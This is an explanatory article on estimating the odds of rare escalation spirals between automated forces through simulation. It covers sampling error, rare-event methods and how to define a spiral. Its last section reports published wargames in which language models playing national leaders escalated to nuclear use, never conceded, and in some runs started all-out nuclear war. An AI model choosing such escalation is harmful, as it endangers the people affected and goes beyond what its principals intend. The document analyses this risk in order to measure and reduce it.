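# Estimating the probability of rare escalation spirals between automated forces in simulation

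## Why can ordinary simulation miss an escalation spiral?

An escalation spiral is a chain of engagements, each provoked by earlier ones, that passes a stated size or severity within a stated time. An engagement is one use of force by one side against the other. Students of war have long studied spirals between human commanders, but spirals between automated forces are a newer subject. If both sides let machines decide when to shoot, each side's fire can set off the other's, and the chain may grow far beyond what either government intended before anyone has understood the first shot.

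Simulation is a suitable way to estimate the probability of such a chain, but the task is difficult because the chain should be very rare between competently built systems. Statisticians have methods for estimating very small probabilities, and engineers use them in aviation and road traffic. No published study appears to apply them to escalation between two armed autonomous forces. The evidence on how well they would work there comes from those two fields, point-process theory (the mathematics of events scattered through time, which may set off further events), and studies of language models.

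### From a false track to a flash war

Suppose two forces, A and B, face each other across a strait, each with air-defence batteries on the ground and armed drones in the air. Interference from a nearby radar makes a false missile track appear on A's screens. One of A's batteries, in automatic mode, fires an interceptor, which finds no missile, locks onto one of B's patrol drones instead and destroys it. B's drones are programmed to strike any launcher that fires on them, so a second drone hits the battery. A's other batteries treat that strike as the start of an attack and fire on everything B has in the air, and B's batteries respond. A minute or two has passed, and the duty officers on both sides are still working out whether the first track was real.

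The sequence is invented, but its early links have precedents. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 2 April, a US Patriot air-defence battery registered a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", not knowing or not remembering that it was in auto-fire mode, where "ready" amounted to an order to shoot. The battery fired, and its missile brought down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Investigators never settled why the missile hit the aircraft. About a week earlier, the pilot of a US F-16 had destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft. Neither incident escalated further. Everyone involved was on the same side, and Scharre credits the human operators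 with regaining control before single mistakes could turn into mass fratricide.

The name "flash war" for a runaway exchange comes from finance. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the start to an automated program that took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken hours. High-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell in milliseconds, reacted to the sale and to each other, and the price collapsed. Scharre is most closely associated with the military analogy, but the phrase had appeared by April 2015 in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), a Defense One essay by his CNAS colleague Alexander Velez-Green. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre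 points out that nobody has the authority to call a time-out in war.

The official account of the crash is disputed. Scharre notes that the US Justice Department indicted a London trader in 2015 for manipulating the market, and that independent researchers suspect several causes acting together. On his reading, the various analyses agree that the algorithms at least made the crash worse, whatever began it. That is enough for the analogy, since either a false radar track or a bad policy could start a flash war.

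The usual reply is that weapon flight times slow most exchanges. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre himself estimated that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive and a back-and-forth several hours, with cyberspace as the exception. Human authorisation slows things further, because a decision cycle can run no faster than the person making the decision, as The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* observes. How long people will keep that role is uncertain. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argued in September 2026 that AI-enabled targeting will produce decisions especially unsuited to direct human control. For now, these delays limit the danger to short ranges, automatic defensive modes and computer networks. Spirals are therefore rarer but still possible, and ordinary simulation can easily miss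 rare events.

A second example in the Defense One essay helps to show why. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon drove a textbook on fly genetics above $23.6 million. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27% each round, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million after 52 rounds. Any simulation of the two rules would show the spiral on its first run, because the rules involve no chance.

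A first test would expose two air-defence systems that reliably escalated. The worrying pair behaves well in nearly every encounter and escalates only when several unlikely conditions coincide, as a false track, a forgotten firing mode and a passing aircraft did in 2003. Each added condition makes the coincidence much rarer. Four independent conditions that each hold in one encounter out of 32 all hold in about one encounter in a million.

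An accident with a one-in-a-million chance can still happen too often if there are millions of opportunities for it. Scharre reports that during the invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition had 60 Patriot batteries in the field while its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and that a Pentagon task force put the possible encounters between batteries and aircraft in the millions. At a one-in-a-million chance per encounter, three million encounters would produce three accidents on average.

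### What an engagement simulation contains

The historical record contains no count of automated spirals per encounter, so an analyst who wants a probability has to simulate the encounter. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) finds no known case of accidental war, but it does find cases of unintended escalation, which it divides into two kinds. In accidental escalation, a state commits an escalatory act without meaning to, for example through a malfunction. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts deliberately but does not know that it is crossing the adversary's red line. In the invented exchange over the strait, A's first shot is accidental, while B's reply is closer to inadvertent because it follows a rule that B's commanders chose on purpose.

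An engagement simulation has two policies, one for each side, and a physical model. A policy is the rule, hand-written or learned, that an automated system uses to turn what it observes into actions. For example, a policy can be "strike any launcher that fires on you" or a trained neural network that turns radar returns into firing commands. The physical model moves the aircraft and missiles, works out what each sensor can detect and determines whether each shot hits.

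Everything else is a random input: where the patrols are, whether a sensor reports something that is not there, and how many seconds a supervisor takes to react. According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, some existing air-defence systems give a supervisor a short time to react, and whether the supervisor does so in time can decide whether a chain stops at two shots or continues. The probabilities assumed for these inputs together make up the scenario distribution.

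Each run draws one set of inputs from the scenario distribution and then advances in small time steps. At each step the sensors report, the two policies choose their actions, and the physical model computes the results. The run produces a log of engagements, which the analyst checks against the definition of a spiral. If the inputs include every random element, including any randomness in the policies themselves, they determine the outcome. The probability of a spiral, *p*, is therefore the total probability of all the input combinations that lead to one. When *p* is very small, ordinary sampling seldom draws any of these combinations.

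### Counting, and how far off the count will be

The ordinary way to estimate *p* is naive Monte Carlo, which means running the simulation many times with its usual random inputs and counting how often a spiral occurs. If *n* runs produce *k* spirals, the estimate is *k*/*n*. This estimate is right on average for any *n*, but individual estimates can scatter widely around that average.

Each run gets a score of 1 if it contains a spiral and 0 if it does not, so the average score is *p*, the probability of a spiral. Squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so the average squared score is also *p*. The variance of one score is the average square minus the square of the average, or *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent runs divides the variance by *n*, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

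On its own that number can mislead. A standard deviation of one in ten thousand sounds small, but it is a hundred times the quantity of interest if *p* is one in a million. The useful measure is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability:

relative error = √((1 − *p*)/(*np*))

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is nearly 1 and the formula is approximately 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of spirals in the batch. Precision therefore depends on the number of spirals, and runs without a spiral add almost nothing, however many there are. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 100 spirals, however small *p* is, and collecting them takes (1 − *p*)/(0.01*p*) runs.

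| True probability per run | Runs needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 999,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99,999,900 |

If a spiral has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run, estimating that probability by counting spirals takes about 100 million runs. When escalation is common, as in some published wargames between language models, the top rows of the table apply and counting works well.

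### Clean runs and slow runs

Test teams rarely have 100 million runs. Suppose a team has 10,000, and all of them are clean. If each run has probability *p* of a spiral, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). If *p* were one in a thousand, a batch of 10,000 would be clean only about once in 22,000 tries, so the team can reasonably reject that value. If *p* were one in ten thousand, the batch would be clean 37% of the time. At one in a million it would be clean 99% of the time, so the team could hardly distinguish that risk from a pair of policies that can never spiral, which would always produce a clean batch. A clean batch does support an upper bound on *p*, but with 10,000 runs that bound is far above one in a million.

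The usual error bar makes this problem worse. Analysts do not know *p*, so they usually put the estimate *k*/*n* into the formula for the standard deviation. If the batch contains no spirals, the estimate and the standard deviation are both zero, as if the team had measured the probability exactly.

A batch of runs that contains a spiral can be just as misleading as one that doesn't. If the true probability of a spiral is one in a million per run, about 90% of batches of 100,000 runs will contain no spiral, and the estimate from each will be zero. The other batches will contain at least one, so their estimates will be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the true probability.

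More computing reduces the error slowly, because the error falls with the square root of the number of runs. Halving it takes four times as many runs. A simulation that finishes in a thousandth of a second can complete 100 million runs in a little over a day on one processor, but simulations with detailed sensor models and large learned policies are much slower. At one minute per run, 100 million runs take 190 years on one processor, or about ten weeks on a thousand. At ten minutes per run, a thousand processors would take nearly two years. The result would hold for one pair of policies under one scenario distribution, so a software update on either side would mean starting again. If the true probability were one in ten million, all of these times would be ten times longer.

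Ordinary simulation uses nearly all of its computation on encounters in which no spiral occurs. If the probability of a spiral is one in a million, 100 million runs will produce only about 100 spirals, and the estimate depends on those 100. Both known solutions focus more of the computation on situations closer to a spiral.

Importance sampling changes the odds and then corrects for the change. If false tracks occur in one encounter out of a thousand, the analyst can make them occur in every second run and count each spiral that grew out of a false track as one five-hundredth of a spiral, because the simulation has made false tracks 500 times too common. Multilevel splitting reaches the event in stages. A chain of a dozen engagements must first reach its third engagement and then its sixth, so the analyst can keep the runs that reach the third, copy them, and continue the copies with fresh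 random inputs. If one run in a hundred reaches the first stage, one in a hundred of those reaches the second, and one in a hundred of those becomes a spiral, the one-in-a-million probability is the product of three probabilities of one in a hundred. The table gives 9,900 runs for a probability of one in a hundred.

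## How can an escalation spiral be defined so that it has a probability?

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can estimate an event's probability only if a program can detect the event in the log of a run. A description such as "the exchange got out of hand" is too vague. Scholars of escalation have good reasons for leaving the concept loose. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist only in the participants' minds. In 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in western Bosnia purely because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. A simulation log contains no such thresholds, so the analyst has to choose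 a measurable substitute.

### The event

Start a clock at the first engagement of a run. Let *S*(*t*) be the severity of the exchange *t* minutes later, a number that the program computes from the log and that can rise but never fall. Choose a threshold *s*, and let *T* be the first time at which *S*(*t*) reaches *s*. If the severity never gets that far, or nobody fires at all, *T* is infinite. Finally, choose a time limit *H*, the horizon. The event is *T* < *H*, and its probability is

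*p* = P(*T* < *H*)

P is the probability over the scenario distribution, so changing that distribution changes *p*, even if the two policies stay the same. If the analyst leaves false radar tracks out of the inputs, no run can contain the exchange over the strait, because it began with a false track.

### Four ways to measure severity

The simplest severity measure is the number of engagements. It requires no judgement about how bad each one was, but it doesn't reflect what the weapons hit. Thirty interceptors fired at thirty decoys would reach a threshold of 30, but three shots would not, even if the last missile hit a crowded port. The count also depends on how engagements are defined, because a salvo of four missiles at one aircraft could be one engagement or four. Counting each decision to fire as one engagement makes sense here, since a spiral is a chain of decisions that provoke other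 decisions.

Losses are closer to what people care about. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, measure the size of wars in battle deaths because counts of military deaths tend to be more reliable than other counts, and they accept that this understates a war's full impact. For automated forces, battle deaths could miss nearly all the losses, since two drone fleets can destroy each other without killing anyone. Counting destroyed equipment as well helps, but it requires deciding how many drones equal one crewed aircraft. The two probably shouldn't count equally. An essay in the Australian defence publication The Forge cites wargames and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which the loss of a drone drew less aggressive retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. A definition based on losses would also wrongly count single disasters as spirals.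 When the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, 290 people died without any exchange of fire between the two. The same definition would give a score of zero to a long exchange in which every missile missed.

An escalation ladder ranks kinds of action from mild to extreme, and the severity of a run is the highest rung either side has reached. The best-known ladders are by Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, who published one with 16 rungs in 1962 and one with 44 in *On Escalation* (1965). A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) describes the longer one as going from an "ostensible crisis" to a "spasm war", in which a country fires its entire arsenal. Kahn meant it as an aid to understanding rather than a rigid template, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review.

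Kahn's ladders fit automated exchanges badly. More than half of the rungs on the 44-rung version involve nuclear weapons. Lo, Ng and Lo point out in *Reconstructing the Ladder* that it has no rung for a border skirmish, and that "show of force" covers everything from sponsored terrorist attacks to artillery duels. The whole exchange over the strait might therefore fit on one rung. The ladders also include actions that involve no fighting. On the 1962 version, a "limited evacuation" ranks two rungs above "limited military confrontations", so a government could raise the severity by moving people out of a city.

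An analyst can instead write a ladder for the two forces in question. Some rungs could come from an exchange in February 2018, which The Forge recounts. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then struck the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm things down. But even a tailored ladder gives fifty strikes on one rung the same score as a single strike. Some steps also have no obvious order, such as RAND's example of the first conventional bombing of a city and the first gas attack on a military target.

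The last of the four measures, spread, is the number of regions or classes of target the fighting has reached. It suits a scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in which one border violation triggers an automated response that crosses a deeper boundary, and so on until the war is global. But spread wrongly counts it as a spiral when a damaged drone drifts over a third country and is shot down there, and it misses an exchange that destroys two fleets inside one small patrol area. Spread also depends on what counts as a place. After Iran destroyed a US surveillance drone in 2019, the United States retaliated with cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries, which wouldn't appear on a map of explosions.

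The engagement count is the best default for a simulated exchange because it needs no weights and rises in small steps. Reporting losses as well catches short, deadly chains that the count misses.

### Telling a spiral from a large battle

A planned missile barrage can reach any of these thresholds within minutes. Clauset and colleagues say a war can become large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time, or escalating. With a short horizon, a conflict can't become large by lasting a long time, but the definition must still distinguish a heavy opening attack from a spiral. Clauset and colleagues measure escalation as the ratio of one year's deaths to the previous year's. Taken minute by minute, this ratio would detect fast growth, but it would also detect a planned attack that opens with a few scouts and ends with a barrage.

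One criterion is to count only engagements caused by earlier engagements. If the policies are hand-written rules, the simulation can record which shot triggered each reply, so the log forms a tree. A learned policy may have no explicit trigger to record. Causation alone is also too broad a criterion, because it includes every defensive shot. If A sends 200 attack drones and B fires an interceptor at each, half of the 400 engagements are replies, but no chain of replies is longer than one step. The length of the longest chain is therefore more informative than the number of replies. Even a long chain can consist of human decisions, as in the 2018 exchange, where one strike led to the next but Israel's leaders chose their strikes.

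Another criterion is severity beyond what either side's orders authorised. This resembles a concern in the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". (According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.) The criterion fails when orders authorise single shots without limiting their total. B's rule of striking any launcher that fires on it authorises every strike it produces, so even fifty strikes would not exceed B's orders. The criterion would also count the Patriot battery's shot at a non-existent missile in 2003 as a spiral, though it led to no exchange.

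Commanders could fix this by stating in advance a ceiling for a whole exchange, say five strikes in ten minutes, which would also be a natural choice for the threshold *s*. But RAND doubts that leaders always know their limits before an actual attack forces them to decide.

The most useful test is a counterfactual run, which repeats a run that reached the threshold but disables one side's automatic replies. It keeps all the original random inputs and still allows planned attacks and human orders. If the severity still reaches the threshold, those replies weren't necessary for the exchange to become large.

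The analyst should do this once for each side. Suppose the threshold is 300 engagements, which the drone raid exceeds with 400. Without B's interceptors, only A's 200 attacks remain, so an analyst who tested only B would wrongly call the raid a spiral. Without A's automatic replies, all 400 engagements remain, because A was carrying out a plan rather than replying to B. In the exchange over the strait, disabling either side's replies ends the chain within two engagements. A spiral is then a run in which *T* < *H* when both sides reply, but not when either side's automatic replies are off.

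The two runs are comparable only if each random draw is tied to a particular event, such as whether A's seventh missile hits. Otherwise, removing the replies changes which draw each later event gets, and the difference between the runs may be due to chance. A force that doesn't shoot back may also be destroyed faster, so the test can miss a real spiral if the analyst measures severity by losses.

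The test also needs two sides that respond to each other. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023 with 29 experienced national security professionals. The organisers had scripted the rival state's moves to lead the players up the escalation ladder. The rival would have escalated whatever the players did, so its escalation is not evidence of a spiral.

Since the counterfactual test only removes runs, P(*T* < *H*) is at least the probability of a spiral. If the scenario distribution contains no planned attacks and no human orders to fire, the two probabilities should be nearly equal, and the analyst can work with the simpler event, *T* < *H*.

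### Why the horizon should match human intervention

*H* should be the time people need to notice the exchange, understand it, decide to stop it and get the order through to the weapons. During that time, the machines alone determine how far the chain goes. After that, leaders can start to manage the crisis, although their methods are slow. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that Cold War crisis management relied on decisions that took hours rather than seconds.

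A horizon *H* of one day would include ordinary battles that leaders chose to fight, and a horizon of one second would exclude chains that nobody could have stopped. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) gives an example of how little time there can be. The Phalanx gun on US warships can engage incoming missiles automatically, because waiting for a crew member's approval could mean losing the ship. Leys considers a supervisor "at best irrelevant" once the loop runs too fast for human reactions. *H* therefore depends on how long an override takes, not just on whether an operator has that power. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers systems with an operator override as well as those without one.

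Intervention time may soon matter more. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, fewer chains would start without someone's consent, but defensive systems in automatic mode would still need a time horizon.

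Reaction times vary, and using their average for *H* can understate the risk. Suppose a supervisor takes two minutes in nine runs out of ten and ten minutes in the other. The average is 2.8 minutes, so a chain that needs four minutes to reach the threshold looks safe, but in one run out of ten it gets there before the supervisor reacts. It's better to treat *H* as a random input and draw a new value for each run. The program should also count an engagement at launch, since a supervisor may be unable to recall a missile in flight.

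### Per encounter, per crisis, per year

A probability also needs a unit of exposure, which could be an encounter, a crisis or a year. In most simulations, one run is one encounter, such as a patrol passing within range of a battery. A crisis lasts days or weeks and includes many encounters, with forces on higher alert. A year contains many encounters and perhaps no crisis.

If encounters are independent, the chance of at least one spiral in *N* of them is one minus the chance that all *N* are clean:

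1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A small two-sided model of return fire produces *p* = 7.3 in 10 million per encounter. With 10,000 encounters a year, the formula gives a probability of about 0.7% over one year and about 7% over ten. The same *p* can therefore look negligible or alarming, depending on whether the risk is reported per encounter, per year or per decade.

The encounters also have to be of the kind the analyst simulated. Suppose that 9,900 of the year's encounters happen in calm conditions, with a one-in-10-million chance each, and 100 happen during a crisis, with a one-in-10,000 chance each. The calm encounters contribute about 0.1% to the annual probability and the crisis encounters about 1%, so a simulation of only calm patrols would miss most of the risk. The analyst should estimate a separate probability per crisis and combine it with an estimate of how often crises occur. *Non-Great-Power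 Conflict and AI Risk* similarly separates how often great powers get involved in smaller wars from how often the fighting escalates.

Encounters are unlikely to be fully independent, because batteries on the same side may run the same software. Suppose all spirals come from a faulty update that is in service one year in 100. The probability per encounter in a faulty year must then be 100 times higher, or 73 in a million, to keep the long-run average at 7.3 in 10 million. A faulty year has a 52% chance of at least one spiral, and the annual probability across all years falls to 0.52%. If the fault affects one year in 1,000 instead, the annual probability falls to 0.1%, but a faulty year would average about seven spirals, unless the first one started a war or made both sides switch their systems off.

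Correlation can't raise the annual probability above *N* times *p*, here 0.73%, as long as *p* is the right average. But it makes that average harder to estimate, because a team that tests the software in a good year will find no risk, however many runs it does.

### Moving the threshold

The choice of *s* can matter more than any other part of the definition. In a simple chain where each engagement provokes one reply with probability one half and otherwise the shooting stops, reaching *n* engagements takes *n* − 1 replies in a row, so the probability is (1/2)^(*n* − 1).

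| Threshold (engagements) | Probability after the first shot |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 |
| 30 | 1 in 536,870,912 |

Moving the threshold from 10 to 20 makes the event 1,024 times rarer, though nothing about the two forces has changed. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises between language models, shows a milder version of this pattern, in which threats were common, tactical nuclear use was less common, and all-out nuclear war was rare.

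Some probabilities fall much more slowly as the threshold rises. In the data that Clauset and colleagues use, the median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. For wars above about 7,000 battle deaths, the data fit a power law in which the share of wars that reach a given size falls roughly as that size to the power −0.53. Doubling the threshold still leaves about 69% of the wars above it. That exponent describes entire wars, and Clauset and colleagues warn that even their annual figures may not describe days or single battles, so an analyst can't use it for a ten-minute exchange between drones. The analyst has to run the simulation to find out whether the probability of such an exchange falls steeply or slowly with its size.

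Analysts should therefore report P(*T* < *H*) as a curve over a range of thresholds, and state the horizon and the scenario distribution next to it. Naive Monte Carlo needs no extra runs to produce the curve. The program records the highest severity that each run reaches before *H*, and the fraction of runs at or above *s* estimates the probability for that threshold. Governments that disagree about what counts as a spiral can each find the probability for their own threshold. A curve also makes it harder to make a system look safer by choosing a convenient threshold. In the simple chain above, a developer who reported only the threshold of 30 could claim a risk about a thousand times smaller than one who reported only 20.

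## How often do automated opponents escalate in published simulations?

The best-known simulations of automated opponents, in which language models play national leaders in a crisis, suggest that escalation is common. In 20 of the 21 games in one set, at least one side crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons. If spirals are that common, importance sampling and multilevel splitting aren't worth using. But escalation rates vary enormously with the model and the rules of the game, and these games don't simulate weapons that react within seconds.

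### Twenty games out of 21

The 21 games come from *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

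The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions described in words. Each action also had a number that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", started at 125, and firing nuclear weapons at the enemy started at 450. Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game.

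The paper reports 95% for two different results, which has led to some confusion. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, and at least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of them. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) misreports the first figure as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, which was 100%.

The second figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it includes every game that reached 450 or higher, and two of the rungs above 450 are only threats. At 850 a side targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it gives a final warning. The paper mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before either had used a weapon. If those were three separate games and none went on to nuclear use, the true count is still 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

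All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. The other two were accidents generated by the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. GPT-5.2 chose the 950 rung in one case and the 725 rung in the other, and accidents raised both to 1,000, the rung for all-out nuclear war.

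### An average score can hide the worst runs

Payne's thresholds at least define events that either happen or don't. An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), mainly used an average, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. It simulated eight nations at a time, all run by the same language model, and compared five models that newer ones have long since replaced. Each simulation lasted 14 one-day turns and started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to nuclear strikes, and a separate language model described the consequences. Each model played each starting situation ten times, for 150 runs in all.

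Rivera and colleagues gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. They added up each nation's scores for a turn and averaged the totals over the eight nations. On this scale, five acts of non-violent escalation count as much as one nuclear strike. The results from the neutral starting situation show how this weighting affects the ranking. Action counts are averages per run, summed over all eight nations.

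| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear escalation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | 33.2 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 36.5 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

Llama-2-Chat has the lowest average score, so an analyst who relied on that score to choose the safest policy would pick it, even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high but committed no violent acts. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4-Base, although GPT-4-Base ordered 17 times as many nuclear strikes.

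The nuclear counts are more useful, but they aren't probabilities either. Llama-2-Chat's average of 0.4 means four nuclear actions in ten runs. These could all have happened in one run or each in a different run, so the share of runs with any nuclear use was between 10% and 40%. GPT-3.5's 12 nuclear actions could have happened in any number of runs from one to ten.

Rivera and colleagues found statistically significant initial escalation in all five models and no significant de-escalation in any of them over the 14 days. Escalation was also hard to predict. In several runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than 50% in a single turn.

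### Is it the models or the games?

Frequent escalation could come from the models or from the games. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models' training text contributes to it. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Strategists have written much less about accepting defeat, so the work models are trained on contains few examples of backing down.

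League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had language models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own agendas and could make any move instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players resorted to nuclear weapons only in a third version, which gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

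Payne's games gave players strong incentives to escalate. After each turn, the side that had acted at the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game, and most games ended that way. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. The scenarios added to the pressure. In one, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, whichever side held more territory after 15 turns won an entire mineral deposit.

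Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 escalate much more. It reached 450 or higher in 17% of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games, and its median highest rung rose from 175 to 900. These samples are small, and the six count its game against itself twice. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, such as a threatened coup or an imminent attack, so Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Claude's median was about 850 with or without a deadline.

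Escalation also depends on who is playing. In Rivera and colleagues' study, all the models got the same national goals and menu of actions, but GPT-3.5 took 29 nuclear actions in 30 runs and GPT-4 took none. In one of Payne's scenarios, a test of alliance leadership, Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going above 125. People also seem to play these games differently from models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional US-China crisis, and *AI Arms and Influence* describes those models as significantly more aggressive than the humans.

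So both matter, but how much each contributes is unknown. League and Dawson say that they had too few runs to identify the cause, and that their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the goals and the free choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only those two things. That should be enough, because with 300 runs split evenly over the four combinations, each rate would have a 95% margin of error of at most about 11 percentage points, far smaller than the difference between almost no nuclear use and nearly universal use.

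### What the samples support

Counting works well when an event is common. When 20 of 21 games cross the threshold, the relative error is about 5%, and the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 76.2% to 99.9%. If the true rate were 76.2%, 20 or more of 21 games would cross the threshold only 2.5% of the time. If it were 99.9%, 20 or fewer would do so equally rarely. The same calculation gives very different results for the rarer outcomes.

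| Outcome | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A side reaches 450 or higher (Payne) | 20 of 21 | 76.2% to 99.9% |
| A side deliberately starts all-out nuclear war (Payne) | 1 of 21 | 0.1% to 23.8% |
| GPT-4 takes a nuclear action (Rivera and colleagues) | 0 of 30 | 0% to 11.6% |
| Any event that three runs fail to produce | 0 of 3 | 0% to 70.8% |

The last row uses three runs as an illustration, because League and Dawson report only "a few runs" for each version of their game. If three runs of a version all ended without nuclear use, the true probability of nuclear use could still be as high as 70.8%. A game that led to nuclear use half the time would produce three runs without nuclear use one time in eight.

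Payne's 21 games are enough to show that models often crossed the 450 threshold, but they barely constrain estimates of how often a model would choose all-out nuclear war. The upper end of the interval for that probability is about 200 times the lower end. If the true probability is one in 21, estimating it with a relative error of 10% would take 2,000 games. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 21 games, so 2,000 games would produce about 74 million words, which is expensive but possible. If the true probability is one in a million, the same precision would take 100 million games and produce about 3.7 trillion words.

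The two accidental wars depended on an accident rate that Payne chose. If a nuclear-level action had a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong instead of one in ten, wars that begin with a single accident would be about a thousand times rarer. Twenty-one games would almost certainly include none of them, even with the same model policies.

Restraint also makes escalation rarer and therefore harder to measure. GPT-4-Base, which lacks GPT-4's training in following instructions and avoiding harm, ordered about 20 nuclear strikes per run. Ten runs are more than enough to show that this policy is dangerous. GPT-4 ordered none in 30 runs, but that is too few runs to distinguish a policy that never uses nuclear weapons from one that uses them in one crisis out of ten. Anyone building automated weapons would presumably want a rate far below one in ten, which would make spirals too rare to estimate by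 simple counting.

These intervals also treat the runs as random draws from a single scenario distribution. Nine of Payne's games were open-ended and 12 had deadlines, and a different mix could have given a different rate. More runs don't fix a bias in the setup. League and Dawson compare running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the game. A thousand runs would put the probability of an invasion close to 100%, but this would reflect the history books in the training data, not the simulated situation.

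### From national leaders to weapons

These language-model games all simulate national decisions. A turn in Rivera and colleagues' simulations represents a day, and Payne's models wrote an average of about 1,200 words per decision. An air-defence battery has to decide within seconds, using only radar returns and a firing rule. There is no obvious way to convert a language model's rate of nuclear use over 40 turns into the probability that two batteries exchange 30 shots in ten minutes.

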